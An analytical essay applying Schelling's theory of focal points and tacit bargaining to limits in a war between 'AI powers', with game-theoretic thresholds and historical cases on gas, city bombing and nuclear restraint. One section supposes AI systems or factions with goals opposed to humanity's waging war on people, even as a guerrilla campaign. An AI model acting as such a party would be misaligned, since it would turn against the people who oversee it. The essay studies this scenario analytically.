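# Focal points and thresholds that could limit a war between AI powers

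## How enemies can limit a war without an agreement

In a limited war, each side refrains from using some weapons, or from attacking some targets or places, that it could. The Korean War of 1950 to 1953 is the usual example. American and Chinese armies fought each other for most of it, yet the United States used no atomic weapons and the two governments kept the fighting almost entirely to the Korean peninsula, though no treaty required either limit. In the late 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling explained how enemies who cannot or will not negotiate may still stop at the same line. If the line is conspicuous, each side expects the other to stop there, and so stops there itself.

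His explanation is also relevant to war between AI powers, which he did not have in mind. An AI power is a state whose strength rests on artificial intelligence, or an AI system or faction that directs force on its own behalf. Such enemies could lose a great deal by fighting without restraint, and they could have very little time to negotiate limits.

### Bargaining without words

Schelling argued, first in the article *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957) and then in the book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that enemies can limit a war through tacit bargaining, in which they reach a shared restraint through actions and expectations, without an explicit agreement. A limit, meaning a restraint that both sides keep to, needs at least some mutual recognition. Enemies find even that hard to reach because their interests diverge and their channels of communication tend to fail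 once fighting begins. One government may also prefer to leave limits unsettled, because an enemy who fears an unlimited war will be slower to start one. Either may worry that an offer to discuss limits will look too eager.

Schelling described war as bargaining because enemies hardly ever have completely opposed interests. Except in a war of extermination, some outcomes are bad for both sides, and both gain by avoiding them. He compared this to a strike, which does not succeed by ruining the employer.

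To find out how people reach an understanding without talking, Schelling first set puzzles without conflict, in which the players win or lose together. In one, two people have to meet in New York City on a given day, but neither knows the place or the hour and they cannot communicate. More than half of the people he asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. In another, each player writes down a positive number, and they win if they all write the same one. The rules favour none of the infinitely many numbers, but two-fifths of the players wrote 1.

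Each person in these puzzles is trying to predict the other, so knowing the other's habits is not enough. Each has to find the choice that the other will expect them to make, knowing that the other is looking for the same thing. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, an option that each side picks because it expects the other to pick it, for reasons beyond the payoffs. The number 1 stands out because it is the smallest positive whole number. Grand Central is less obvious, and Schelling suspected that it was the most popular choice because his respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut. A group from somewhere else might have settled on another place, or on none.

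Salience, or how strongly an option stands out, therefore depends on who is looking. The economist Myerson (2009) writes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that focal points can come from anything in a shared culture, history or environment that draws attention to one solution. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2005 award likewise links the ability to coordinate to common frames of reference. Schelling's own evidence was thin. He tried most of his coordination puzzles on about forty people, a sample he called unscientific.

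Enemies do not win and lose together, so he went on to puzzles in which the players want different things. In the one closest to war, two commanders each want as much of a map as they can get without a battle. Each must send troops to a line before learning the other's orders. The troops fight if the lines overlap, and also if the lines leave a gap, because the position is then unstable. A river crosses the map, and 14 of the 22 people who played one commander sent their troops to it, as did 14 of those who played the other. The remaining players chose many different lines. Of the 56 ways to pair one of them from each side, only one would have avoided a battle.

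The river may well leave one commander with the poorer land. The commanders cannot communicate, so that one cannot object, and a fairer line is useless unless the enemy happens to choose it too. Schelling concluded that a limit can hold even if it discriminates against one side, because the question "If not here, where?" has no other answer.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to weapons. By 1960 armies had nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use, and some strategists thought these were just another form of artillery, so the line between nuclear and other weapons no longer meant anything. Schelling disagreed, because he thought a limit gets its authority from both sides expecting it to hold. Physical differences matter only because they help both sides settle on the same limit, and the limits that work best are simple, conspicuous and different in kind from the alternatives.

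### When restraint pays

Two sides that would both prefer a limited war can still end up in a total one, in which each tries to disable the other completely. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) sets out the problem in a table. Each cell lists illustrative payoffs, first to one's own side and then to the enemy.

| | Enemy keeps the war limited | Enemy goes to total war |
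|---|---|---|
| **Own side keeps the war limited** | .4, .4 | 0, .3 |
| **Own side goes to total war** | .3, 0 | .1, .1 |

Each side does better by holding back if its enemy holds back (.4 against .3), and by waging total war if its enemy does (.1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual total war are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own conduct. Choosing a limit is a coordination problem because each side wants to do what the other does, and both prefer mutual restraint (the top left cell) to mutual total war (the bottom right).

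A conspicuous line would not help limit a war if the two sides were in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would cross it even if it were certain that the other would not. In Myerson's example of the game, two friendly players get 3 each, two aggressive players get 2 each, and a lone aggressor gets 5 while its victim gets nothing, so aggression is the better choice whatever the other player does. In Goldstein's table, by contrast, a side that is certain of the other's restraint does better by holding back.

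Certainty is rare in war, so the useful question is how much confidence restraint requires. Let *p* be the chance, as one side sees it, that the enemy will keep to the limit. With chance 1 − *p* the enemy goes to total war. The expected payoffs are then:

- for keeping the war limited: .4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = .4*p*
- for going to total war: .3*p* + .1(1 − *p*) = .1 + .2*p*

Restraint pays when .4*p* is greater than .1 + .2*p*. Taking .2*p* from both sides leaves .2*p* > .1, so *p* must exceed one half. This figure is the belief threshold, the confidence in the enemy's restraint above which a side does better to hold back. (It is a probability. The threshold of a limit is something else, the line on the ground or in conduct where the limit ends.)

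The belief threshold is very sensitive to what a side can gain by going to total war alone. If that payoff rises from .3 to .38, still below the .4 from mutual restraint, total war yields .38*p* + .1(1 − *p*), or .1 + .28*p*. Restraint is then better only if .12*p* > .1, which means that *p* must exceed about .83. A government that puts the chance of enemy restraint at 80 per cent can expect .32 from restraint in either case. It should hold back when the payoff from going to total war alone is .3, because total war is then worth .26, but attack when that payoff is .38, because total war is then worth .324. At .39 the belief threshold is about .91. At .4 even certainty that the enemy will hold back gives no reason to prefer restraint, and above .4 the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

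Schelling had found the same pattern in a model of surprise attack. He assigned a value of 1 to peace, *h* to a successful surprise attack, −*h* to suffering one, and 0 to a simultaneous attack by both sides. A side should refrain only if it puts the chance of an enemy attack below 1 − *h*. That threshold is 50% if a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, and 10% if it is worth nine-tenths as much.

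He wanted to know whether suspicion would build on itself, with each side slightly more likely to attack because the other was. In the basic model it did not. Either both sides refrained, or one had enough reason to attack and the other, seeing this, attacked too. A limit therefore has to satisfy the side more tempted to attack, however patient the other side is. Suspicion did build gradually in a later version, where each side responded to danger by making its warning system more sensitive. This caught more real attacks but also led to more false alarms and more attacks launched by mistake.

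A focal point can raise *p* without changing the payoffs. The enemy will keep to a limit only if it wants a limited war and stops at the same line as this side. Suppose this side is 90 per cent sure that the enemy wants a limited war, but there are two equally plausible lines. If stopping at the wrong line counts as a breach, *p* is .9 × .5, or .45. That is below one half, so by the figures in the table this side should go to total war, even though it would prefer a limited one and is nearly sure that its enemy would too. If one line is so obvious that the enemy would choose it nine times in ten, *p* rises to .81 and restraint becomes the better choice. Where attacking alone is worth .38, however, *p* would have to reach .83, so restraint would still be the worse choice. An obvious line can make up for a good deal of uncertainty about where to stop, but the same line may hold in one war and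 fail in another where striking first brings a larger advantage.

Most wars involve a long series of choices rather than the single one in the table, and this can favour restraint. In Myerson's example, two players play his prisoner's dilemma and then a coordination game, in which they get 5 each if both are friendly and 2 each if both are aggressive. Both can follow the rule of being friendly until someone is aggressive, and aggressive from then on. Cheating then gains a player 2 in the first game (5 instead of 3) but loses it 3 in the second (2 instead of 5), so neither cheats. Schelling saw something like this in war. A side may accept a limited defeat rather than cross the line, because once the line is gone there may be no time to find another.

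The theory does not give the odds that a limit will hold. Schelling acknowledged this, and thought the limits kept in Korea and the absence of gas warfare in the Second World War were more persuasive than all his puzzles. Theorists also disagree about how readily players reach the better equilibrium. In a similar game of war and peace, Schelling expected rational players who knew each other's payoffs to settle on peace. The Nobel Prize's *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) notes that some game theorists do not share this view. With the payoffs in that version (4 each for peace, 2 each for war, 3 for attacking alone and 0 for the victim), peace is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to choose it. The theory does offer a way to compare proposed limits, by how far each would raise *p* and how much a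 side could gain by breaking it.

### Who would be fighting

War between AI powers covers three pairings, which differ in who has to recognise the line.

The first case is a war between two states that use AI. People still lead both sides, though AI may plan operations, steer weapons and advise on what the enemy will do next. Nearly all existing research on advanced AI and war deals with great powers, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), and the most common pair is the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race between them would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

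The war could also be about AI itself. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes a self-interested case for attacking a rival before it builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which is that the rival could not credibly promise to leave others alone afterwards. In September 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins) reported on one such proposal, aimed at Chinese data centres. Data centres matter because an AI power depends on compute, meaning the chips that train and run AI systems and the buildings and electricity that serve them. Attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine have already opened what *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) calls a new front in war.

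In the second pairing, two AI systems or factions fight each other, and there may be no person deciding where to stop. Schelling's idea of bargaining is broad enough to cover them. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, adds that advanced AIs might be able to bind themselves to promises and threats in ways that people cannot, which could make a limit firmer or a clash harder to avoid. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) offers a little evidence from language models playing a war game against one another. In the basic version, 65 per cent of games ended in war, compared with 42.5 per cent when the models could communicate.

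The third pairing sets an AI system against people. Goldstein considers AI that has goals in conflict with human ones, can reason about what an opponent will do, and has roughly human-level power, because much weaker systems would pose little threat and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. The AI side would not need a government. It could be a single agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a company or union of different systems, and the war could be a guerrilla campaign inside an existing state. Goldstein argues that such a war would lack many of the focal points that human enemies rely on.

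Four limits might suit one or more of these pairings. A ban on physical attacks would rule out missiles, drones, bombs and on-site sabotage but allow digital attacks through computers and networks, whatever damage they caused. A ban on attacking people would still let each side destroy the other's machines. A territorial limit would keep the fighting inside a boundary both sides know. Under a ban on first strikes against data centres, neither side would attack the other's unless its own had been hit. This restraint has already failed between Russia and Ukraine. Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

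## Six tests for a proposed limit, tried on past wars

Anyone who has to choose among these four limits needs a way to compare them before a war starts. No single author supplies one, but Schelling's reasoning and later research on past wars together suggest six tests. A limit is more likely to hold if it is:

1. recognisable, because the line marks a difference of kind and not of degree
2. observable, so that each side sees a breach (an act that crosses the line), and knows who committed it, in time to respond
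3. two-sided, so that the victim of a breach can answer in kind, with an act of the same type
4. affordable, so that keeping to it costs neither side too much
5. free of halfway stops, which would let a side wear it away in small steps
6. backed by precedent

We can first try these tests on three cases. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe did not use poison gas on the battlefield. The same enemies failed to keep their bombers away from each other's cities between 1939 and 1941. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

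### The reasoning behind the tests

Schelling used the example of gas to explain why a difference of kind matters. Enemies who want to permit some gas have to settle how much, where and in what circumstances. They might permit it only against soldiers, only for the defending side, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might be sensible, and even fairer than a total ban. But enemies who cannot talk have to guess which rule the other has in mind, and a wrong first guess may ruin the chance of any limit. If four partial rules look equally good, two sides that each pick one will match only a quarter of the time. With "no gas", neither side has to guess the details. In Korea, the United States could also signal complete abstention from atomic weapons far more clearly than a cap on their size.

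Schelling also proposed a way to test this. Several people, without consulting each other, write down a limit on nuclear weapons, and they win a prize only if their limits match. They may refer to size, targets, users or warning, or they may ban the weapons outright or set no limit at all. He reported no results, but he predicted that people who wrote elaborate rules would find few or no partners, unlike those who wrote simple ones.

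Observability mattered less to him than a line's symbolic character, though he noted that a sharp line makes violations easy to recognise and helps a government control its own commanders. Detection matters more in game theory. The players in Myerson's pair of games stay friendly because they would lose more later than they gained by cheating, but this does not deter a player who can cheat unseen. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth .4 to a side and mutual total war .1, as in Goldstein's table, but that a breach the enemy misses is worth .5. If the enemy notices in time with probability *q*, and then responds with total war, the breach is worth .5(1 − *q*) + .1*q*, or .5 − .4*q*, on average. That is less than .4 only if *q* exceeds one quarter. If an unnoticed breach is worth .7, *q* must exceed one half.

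Detecting a violation is of little use to a victim who cannot respond. Schelling, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, called any understanding about gas "voluntary and reciprocal", enforced only by the threat of using gas in return. Such a threat reduces what a side can gain by breaking the limit, which also lowers the belief threshold. Responding in kind may also contain the damage, because a victim who hits back in a new place with a new weapon leaves the attacker unsure which limits, if any, the victim still accepts.

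Enemies may accept an unfair line, like the river on Schelling's map, but not if it hurts one side too much. Suppose a limit is so harmful to one side that mutual restraint is worth only .32 to it, while the other payoffs in Goldstein's table stay the same. Restraint is then the better choice only if .32*p* > .1 + .2*p*, so that side must put the chance of enemy restraint above .83. If mutual restraint is worth only .3, the side has no reason to prefer restraint even when it is certain the enemy will show it. The harm can also grow during a war. A side that is winning gives up little by sparing a class of targets, but may find the same restraint unbearable once it starts to lose.

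Halfway stops remove the fear that, once one side crosses a line, the two sides will not find another. A side can take a small step, believing the enemy will accept it as the new limit, and then take another. Schelling's example was American help to France in its war in Indochina. The United States sent equipment but no ground troops, which made its limit plain. If it had sent some troops, nobody could have been sure how many more would follow.

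A limit without halfway stops is firmer, but once it breaks there is no obvious place to halt. Schelling thought both sides could have recognised a larger American commitment in Indochina as limited to air support. A fallback like this makes the original limit easier to cross but the consequences less severe. Whether it is worth having depends on how likely a breach is in the first place.

Schelling stressed precedent, calling tradition "the essence of the limits". Some people asked why nuclear weapons deserved a special ban when bows and arrows also kill. He replied that everyone expects soldiers to use bows when it suits them, but a tradition of not using nuclear weapons had led both sides to expect that they might go unused even when using them would be an advantage.

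### Gas in Europe, 1939 to 1945

Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. In the Second, both sides in Europe held large stocks and trained their troops to fight in masks, yet neither used gas as a battlefield weapon there. The limit was easy to recognise, and a gas attack would have left injuries that army doctors knew well. Each side could have retaliated with gas. Neither side gave up much by holding back, because gas had not won the previous war for anyone and an advancing army would have had to cross the ground it had poisoned.

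The case fits the precedent test worst, because armies had used gas in the First World War. All the European combatants had since signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons. Schelling, in the passage on Isegoria, did not think the treaty explained the outcome. It gave the two sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to.

Events elsewhere support him. Italy, a party to the protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. Neither victim could retaliate with gas. German authorities murdered Jews and other prisoners with gas in extermination camps, while the German army used none against Allied soldiers. Fear of retaliation explains this pattern much better than moral revulsion or the treaty does. If either of those had been the main restraint, it should also have protected people who could not retaliate.

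Schelling argues that both sides settled on no gas at all because neither could have known what the other would count as a little. Fear of massive retaliation alone does not explain the choice, since either side could have feared it and still tried a little gas in a remote place, hoping that the enemy would reply on the same scale.

The limit was also never put to its hardest test, and Britain might well have broken it if keeping it had meant defeat. In 1940 British commanders planned to use mustard gas on the beaches if Germany invaded, but the invasion never came. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his staff to study gas attacks on German cities, and they advised against the attacks.

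The limit on gas warfare survived one serious accident in December 1943, when German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was secretly carrying mustard gas, which the Allies had brought to Italy in case they needed to retaliate. The gas injured hundreds of people. Allied doctors traced it to the ship's cargo, and neither side took the disaster as a reason to begin gas warfare.

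### The bombing of cities, 1939 to 1941

On the day Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring governments to promise not to bomb civilians from the air as long as their enemies also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed. German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily within the month, and Poland could not bomb Berlin in return. But Germany and the western powers largely refrained from bombing each other's civilians through the winter.

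The promise left bombers free to attack military targets, and towns are full of railway yards, factories and oil tanks. Whether a raid was permitted depended on what the crew was aiming at, which people on the ground could not see. On 10 May 1940 German crews got lost and bombed the German town of Freiburg, and German propaganda blamed the enemy. Four days later German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam. The British government then allowed its bombers to attack oil plants and railways in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and could still maintain that it was attacking military targets.

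On the night of 24 August 1940, German aircraft bombed London, apparently by mistake and against Hitler's orders. The British could not tell whether the attack was deliberate, and the next night they sent bombers to Berlin. The crews were given industrial targets, but cloud covered the city and many bombs fell elsewhere. More raids on Berlin followed. On 4 September Hitler promised to wipe out British cities, and three days later his air force began the mass bombing of London. By December British crews had orders to aim at the centre of Mannheim, and in July 1941 a directive to Bomber Command made German civilian morale an explicit target.

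The limit on bombing civilians was two-sided, because Britain and Germany could each answer the other's raids, but it failed nearly every other test. It depended on intentions, and a bomb that missed a factory looked the same as one meant for houses. There were many possible targets between an isolated airfield and a residential street, and each government moved from one kind to the next. Precedent was also poor, because Germany had bombed London in the First World War and no treaty specifically regulated bombing from the air.

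Britain also had to give up more to keep the limit. After France fell in June 1940, bombing was almost the only way Britain could strike Germany itself. It had lost too many aircraft in daylight raids, and at night its crews could seldom find anything smaller than a town. A British study in August 1941 found that only about one in three crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

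The reprisal on Berlin complicates the case for answering in kind. When a breach is clear and deliberate, a matching response can show that the victim still accepts the limit and expects the enemy to return to it. After an accident, the same response looks like a new breach to an enemy that does not believe it committed the first one. Good observation therefore matters even more than a credible threat when a limit can be broken by accident.

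The stray bombs may have been more an occasion for escalation than its cause. In *Cooperation under Fire*, the political scientist Legro studied three restraints that the combatants tried to keep, on submarine attacks against civilian ships, on the bombing of civilians and on chemical warfare. He looked for the explanation in the kind of war that each armed force had prepared to fight. His article *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* argues that a force will seize on an accident that seems to justify a means of warfare it already favours, but will let a similar accident pass if it dislikes the means. Britain's air force had planned for years to win wars by bombing the enemy's homeland, while no major army had built its plans around gas. On this account, that difference explains why London led to escalation and Bari did not.

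Legro's account is a strong rival to Schelling's explanation, but it is hard to separate from an explanation based on what a government would lose by restraint. Britain had bombers to use in 1940 because its air force believed in bombing, but it also had few other ways to fight. Legro's account may be most useful for explaining where such losses come from. A government that has spent twenty years preparing one kind of attack gives up more by forgoing it than its enemy might suppose. Similarly, the systems an AI power has built and the operations it has practised could be better evidence of what it will give up than its declarations.

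The submarine rule that Legro studied shows that precise wording is not enough to make a limit hold. By 1936 the main naval powers had agreed that a submarine must put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking it. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, a German submarine whose commander mistook the passenger liner *Athenia* for an armed ship sank it without warning. Within months the rule had largely collapsed. A submarine that surfaced to follow it risked destruction, and Britain could not retaliate with nearly the same effect because it depended on merchant shipping far more than Germany did.

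### Nuclear weapons since 1945

A nuclear explosion is about as observable as an act of war can be. Small nuclear weapons blur the difference in kind between nuclear and conventional weapons, but Schelling thought they strengthened the case for a total ban, because weapons that come in every size offer no natural place to stop between none and all.

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. The political scientist Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, accepts that it explains why the United States and the Soviet Union held back against each other from about the late 1950s. But it does not explain the first ten years or so after 1945, when the United States had at first the only nuclear weapons and then far more than anyone else. It also does not explain restraint against enemies who had none, such as that of the United States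 in Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991, Britain in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, where it did not use nuclear weapons even to avoid defeat.

States without nuclear weapons have also attacked states that had them, as Argentina did in 1982. Tannenwald suggests that such attackers may have counted on a general revulsion against nuclear use.

She attributes part of the restraint to a taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong and dangerous. This explanation is not circular, because the belief is separate from the behaviour. She cites opinion polls, United Nations resolutions and a series of treaties as evidence that the belief exists worldwide. She argues that the record makes no sense without the taboo, but she does not claim that it explains everything. Other possible reasons include public opinion, fear of the long-term consequences and, in some cases, a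 shortage of bombs or of aircraft to carry them.

It is harder to show that moral objection kept a weapon from being used than to show that fear of retaliation is a weak explanation. A government may hold back because it thinks the weapon is wrong, or because it has little use for the weapon and other people's disapproval would hurt it. The weapon goes unused in either case. Tannenwald herself argues that the two motives are difficult to separate, since some practical obstacles may matter politically only because people already object to the weapon.

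Restraint also required little sacrifice in most of these wars. The United States dropped conventional bombs on Vietnam with the explosive force of dozens of Hiroshima bombs, without breaking the nuclear limit. Tannenwald notes that a taboo on one weapon can shield others from criticism, and this makes the limit easier to keep. No nuclear power has yet had to choose between using its weapons and ceasing to exist. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found nuclear use generally unlawful but could not decide whether that rule would bind a state in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake.

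The precedent for nuclear restraint was weak after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and grew stronger with every war in which nuclear weapons stayed unused. Schelling and Tannenwald give different reasons to expect that restraint to last. For Schelling, it rests on what each side expects of the other, and he thought the main inhibition might disappear with the first use. For Tannenwald, people hold back because they think nuclear use is wrong, so their restraint might survive a breach, much as most people go on obeying a law that someone else has broken. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so neither view has been tested.

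### What three cases can prove

| | Gas in Europe | Bombing of cities | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognisable** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Observable** | Yes | Raids yes, intentions no | Yes |
| **Two-sided** | Yes | Yes, between Britain and Germany | Only between nuclear powers |
| **Affordable** | Yes, short of invasion | Less and less | Yes, so far |
| **Free of halfway stops** | Yes | No | Yes |
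| **Backed by precedent** | Mixed | Poor | Poor at first, then strong |
| **Did the limit hold?** | Yes | No | Yes |

The firmest conclusions come from the rows that do not match the outcome. Britain and Germany could retaliate for each other's raids and the limit still failed, so the ability to retaliate in kind does not guarantee that a limit will hold. That ability is not always necessary, since the limit on nuclear weapons held even though North Vietnam could not retaliate in kind. The gas limit held a generation after armies had used gas by the ton, so enemies can overcome a bad precedent.

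The three cases establish much less about the other four tests. Recognisability, observability, affordability and the absence of halfway stops all match the outcome, so these wars can't show which of them mattered. A single hidden cause might lie behind all four. In 1940 gas was of doubtful military use and bombers were very useful, and that difference alone might explain both results.

The exercise is also partly circular. Schelling developed his reasoning with the gas limit and the Korean War in view, so the good fit with gas is not independent evidence. Anyone who fills in the table today knows how each war ended, and may judge a limit tolerable because both sides tolerated it. Tannenwald points out a further weakness in the nuclear record. The Cold War years without nuclear use were also years without conventional wars between the major powers, in a world that two blocs had divided into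 accepted spheres of influence. Three cases are also a small sample. A type of limit that fails half the time will still hold in two wars out of two a quarter of the time.

The tests are therefore better at finding a limit's weaknesses than at estimating the odds that it will hold. Someone judging a new limit can ask which tests it fails and how an enemy could exploit each failure. If a limit fails several tests, as the one on city bombing did, some special reason is needed to expect it to hold.

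### Advancing just short of the line

Halfway stops are the one weakness with a much larger body of evidence, which comes from the political scientist Dan Altman's research on how states take territory. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, compares three ways for an armed robber to get a rich man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take it, threaten to shoot him unless he hands it over, or snatch it and bet that the man will not fight to get it back. The third is a fait accompli, a limited gain that one side takes without permission, hoping the other will give way instead of escalating. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is one of his examples.

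Red lines, meaning acts that a state has announced it will answer with force or some harsher response, are supposed to prevent this. Altman (2015) argues in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that challengers look for gaps in these lines and take as much as they can without crossing them or openly firing on the other side. In one of his cases, the Berlin blockade of 1948 to 1949, Soviet forces closed the roads and railways into West Berlin without attacking the western garrisons. The western powers flew supplies in, and neither side could have stopped the other without shooting first.

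Two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 that Altman counted were aimed at a grey area, either an island between two states or an ambiguous stretch of border. Such grabs seldom led to war. Of the 36 island seizures in his 2018 count, only Argentina's invasion of the Falklands did, and no third country fired a shot to defend the victim of any of them. The two-thirds figure covers only seizures that took place, so a researcher would also have to count the grey areas that no one seized to estimate how much a grey area raises the chance of a seizure.

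Small steps can endanger both the state that takes them and the limit. Altman's book *Taking Territory* draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and shows that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). As of 2018, Altman counted two fights between nuclear powers, one between China and the Soviet Union over a river island in 1969 and one between India and Pakistan at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999. Both were over small pieces of land. The nuclear limit held each time but did not prevent fighting below it.

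These findings apply only partly to limits, because a red line is one side's threat, while a limit needs both sides to keep it. But limits erode the same way, in small steps. In 1940 each government could bomb targets a little closer to the enemy's population without admitting that it had abandoned the rule.

Stating the line more clearly does not always help. Altman prefers tripwires, small forces placed where a challenger cannot advance without attacking them, as Western troops were in Berlin. Even a small advance then means open violence, so the challenger has no intermediate step to take. But the other side may see the deployment as a provocation, or as a fait accompli itself.

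A defender can also move the line, but an earlier line may be harder to recognise. *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation* (Altman and Miller, 2017) points out that states trying to stop another country from getting nuclear weapons can threaten to respond when it enriches uranium, builds a weapon or tests one. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but by then the country has the weapon. Enrichment comes much earlier, but it rises by degrees and offers many places to stop. American statements about Iran have drawn both kinds of line. *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller) quotes President Joe Biden's promise that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon while he was in office, a clear line that left Iran many steps it could take without crossing it. It also quotes his envoy Robert Malley, who warned that the United States would not sit idly by if Iran's progress came "too close for comfort". That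 warning covered the earlier steps but did not identify which one would bring a response.

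## Measuring how strongly people converge on one option

Researchers can measure how recognisable a line is by giving people a set of options, asking each person to choose the one a stranger will also choose, and counting how many pairs match. People do this well when both players want the same thing, but much worse when the two players would gain more from different options. The second case is closer to war, where most limits suit one side better than the other.

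### The coordination index

The usual measure is the coordination index, the chance that two people drawn at random from a group have chosen the same option. Suppose ten people choose among four options. Seven choose the first, two the second, one the third and nobody the fourth. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one person and then another. Both people chose the first option in 7 × 6 = 42 of these draws, and both chose the second in 2 × 1 = 2. The person who chose the third option matches nobody, so the index is 44/90, or about .49. If *n* people choose and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all the options, divided by *n*(*n* − 1).

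People choosing blindly between two options match half the time, so an index of .49 would be unremarkable. With four options, they match only a quarter of the time. The normalised index corrects for this by multiplying the index by the number of options, so that blind choice gives 1 however many options there are. In the example, the normalised index is 4 × 44/90, or 1.96, so the group matched almost twice as often as chance would predict.

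The index averages over everyone, including those who chose an unpopular option. But a government deciding whether to stop at the most obvious line needs to know how often that choice would succeed. In the example, each of the seven people who chose the first option matches six of the other nine, a rate of .67.

Enemies belong to two separate groups, so the researcher multiplies the share of one side that chose each option by the share of the other side that chose it, and adds up the results. In Schelling's map puzzle, 14 of the 22 players on each side chose the river. The chance that two randomly chosen opponents both chose it is 14/22 × 14/22, or about .40, although a commander who went to the river had a .64 chance of finding the enemy there.

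The two sides' choices need to be counted separately, because each side can largely agree on a line while rarely matching the other. If nine-tenths of one side choose the first of two possible lines and nine-tenths of the other side choose the second, two people from the same side match 82 per cent of the time, but two people from opposite sides match only 18 per cent of the time (.9 × .1 + .1 × .9). If one side sees nothing special in either line and splits evenly, the two sides match half the time, however united the other side is.

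### Picking freely and picking to match

People answer differently when they are trying to match a stranger, and more of them converge on one option. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put the same questions to two groups of students. One group could give any answer they liked, while the other tried to give the same answer as an unseen partner. Asked for a positive number, the first group chose 7 most often, but only 11 per cent gave that answer. In the second group, 40 per cent wrote 1, the same share as in Schelling's informal trial. Asked to name a day of the year, about 6 per cent of the first group and 44 per cent of the second chose Christmas Day. Asked to name a flower, 35 per cent of the first group and 67 per cent of the second chose the rose.

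A survey of which limit officials prefer could therefore miss the one they expect an enemy to choose. In *Explaining focal points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) studied how people get from their own preference to what they expect someone else to choose. They gave about fifty people in Amsterdam and a similar number in Nottingham sets of fourteen multiple-choice questions, under three instructions: to pick an answer, to guess what a partner had picked, or to try to match a partner who was also trying to match them.

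The guessing instruction helps separate two theories. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, people match by predicting what someone would choose without much thought, so the answer that most people pick should also be the one they coordinate on. In team reasoning theory, people look for a rule that would work if both followed it. If a list of holiday destinations has three beach resorts and one inland town, few people would pick the town or guess that others had picked it. But the town is the odd one out, so two people looking for a common rule might both choose it.

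The Amsterdam results favoured team reasoning and the Nottingham results favoured cognitive hierarchy theory. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to language models and also sorted the human answers by type. When people in Amsterdam were instead told to coordinate, they moved away from options at the extremes and towards the one that lacked a feature the others shared, and they matched more often. The two cities had different questions, so the contrast may not reflect nationality. The contrast does suggest that people can converge on a line that neither side likes, but do not always reason in the way that would lead them there.

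### When each side prefers a different line

In all those games the players cared only about matching. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested what happens when players also prefer different options. Two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if they chose the same letter. When both letters paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, which gives a 64 per cent chance that two players match. The researchers then made X pay one player $5 and the other $5.10, with the amounts reversed for Y. The chance of a match fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent that tossing coins would give. It was 46 per cent when the larger payment was $6 and 47 per cent when it was $10.

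Players failed to coordinate for different reasons as the gap grew. When the gap was ten cents, many seem to have been too polite. The published percentages imply that about three-quarters of the players disfavoured by X chose it, compared with about a quarter of those it favoured. When the gap was a dollar, players were more likely to choose X if it favoured them, with 61 per cent of those players choosing it, compared with 33 per cent of the others. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, Isoni and Sugden (2025) likewise found that some players declined an advantage that a cue gave them. A side that benefits from a line therefore cannot safely assume that the enemy expects it to take the benefit.

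Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, found that higher stakes helped players match only when both were paid equally and so had no reason to disagree. In their experiment, 288 students chose between slips of paper marked A and B. With equal payments, the chance of a match was 75 per cent for a prize of 50 pence, 72 per cent for £5 and 96 per cent for £15. With unequal payments in the ratio of six to five, it stayed at about 50 per cent at all three stake levels.

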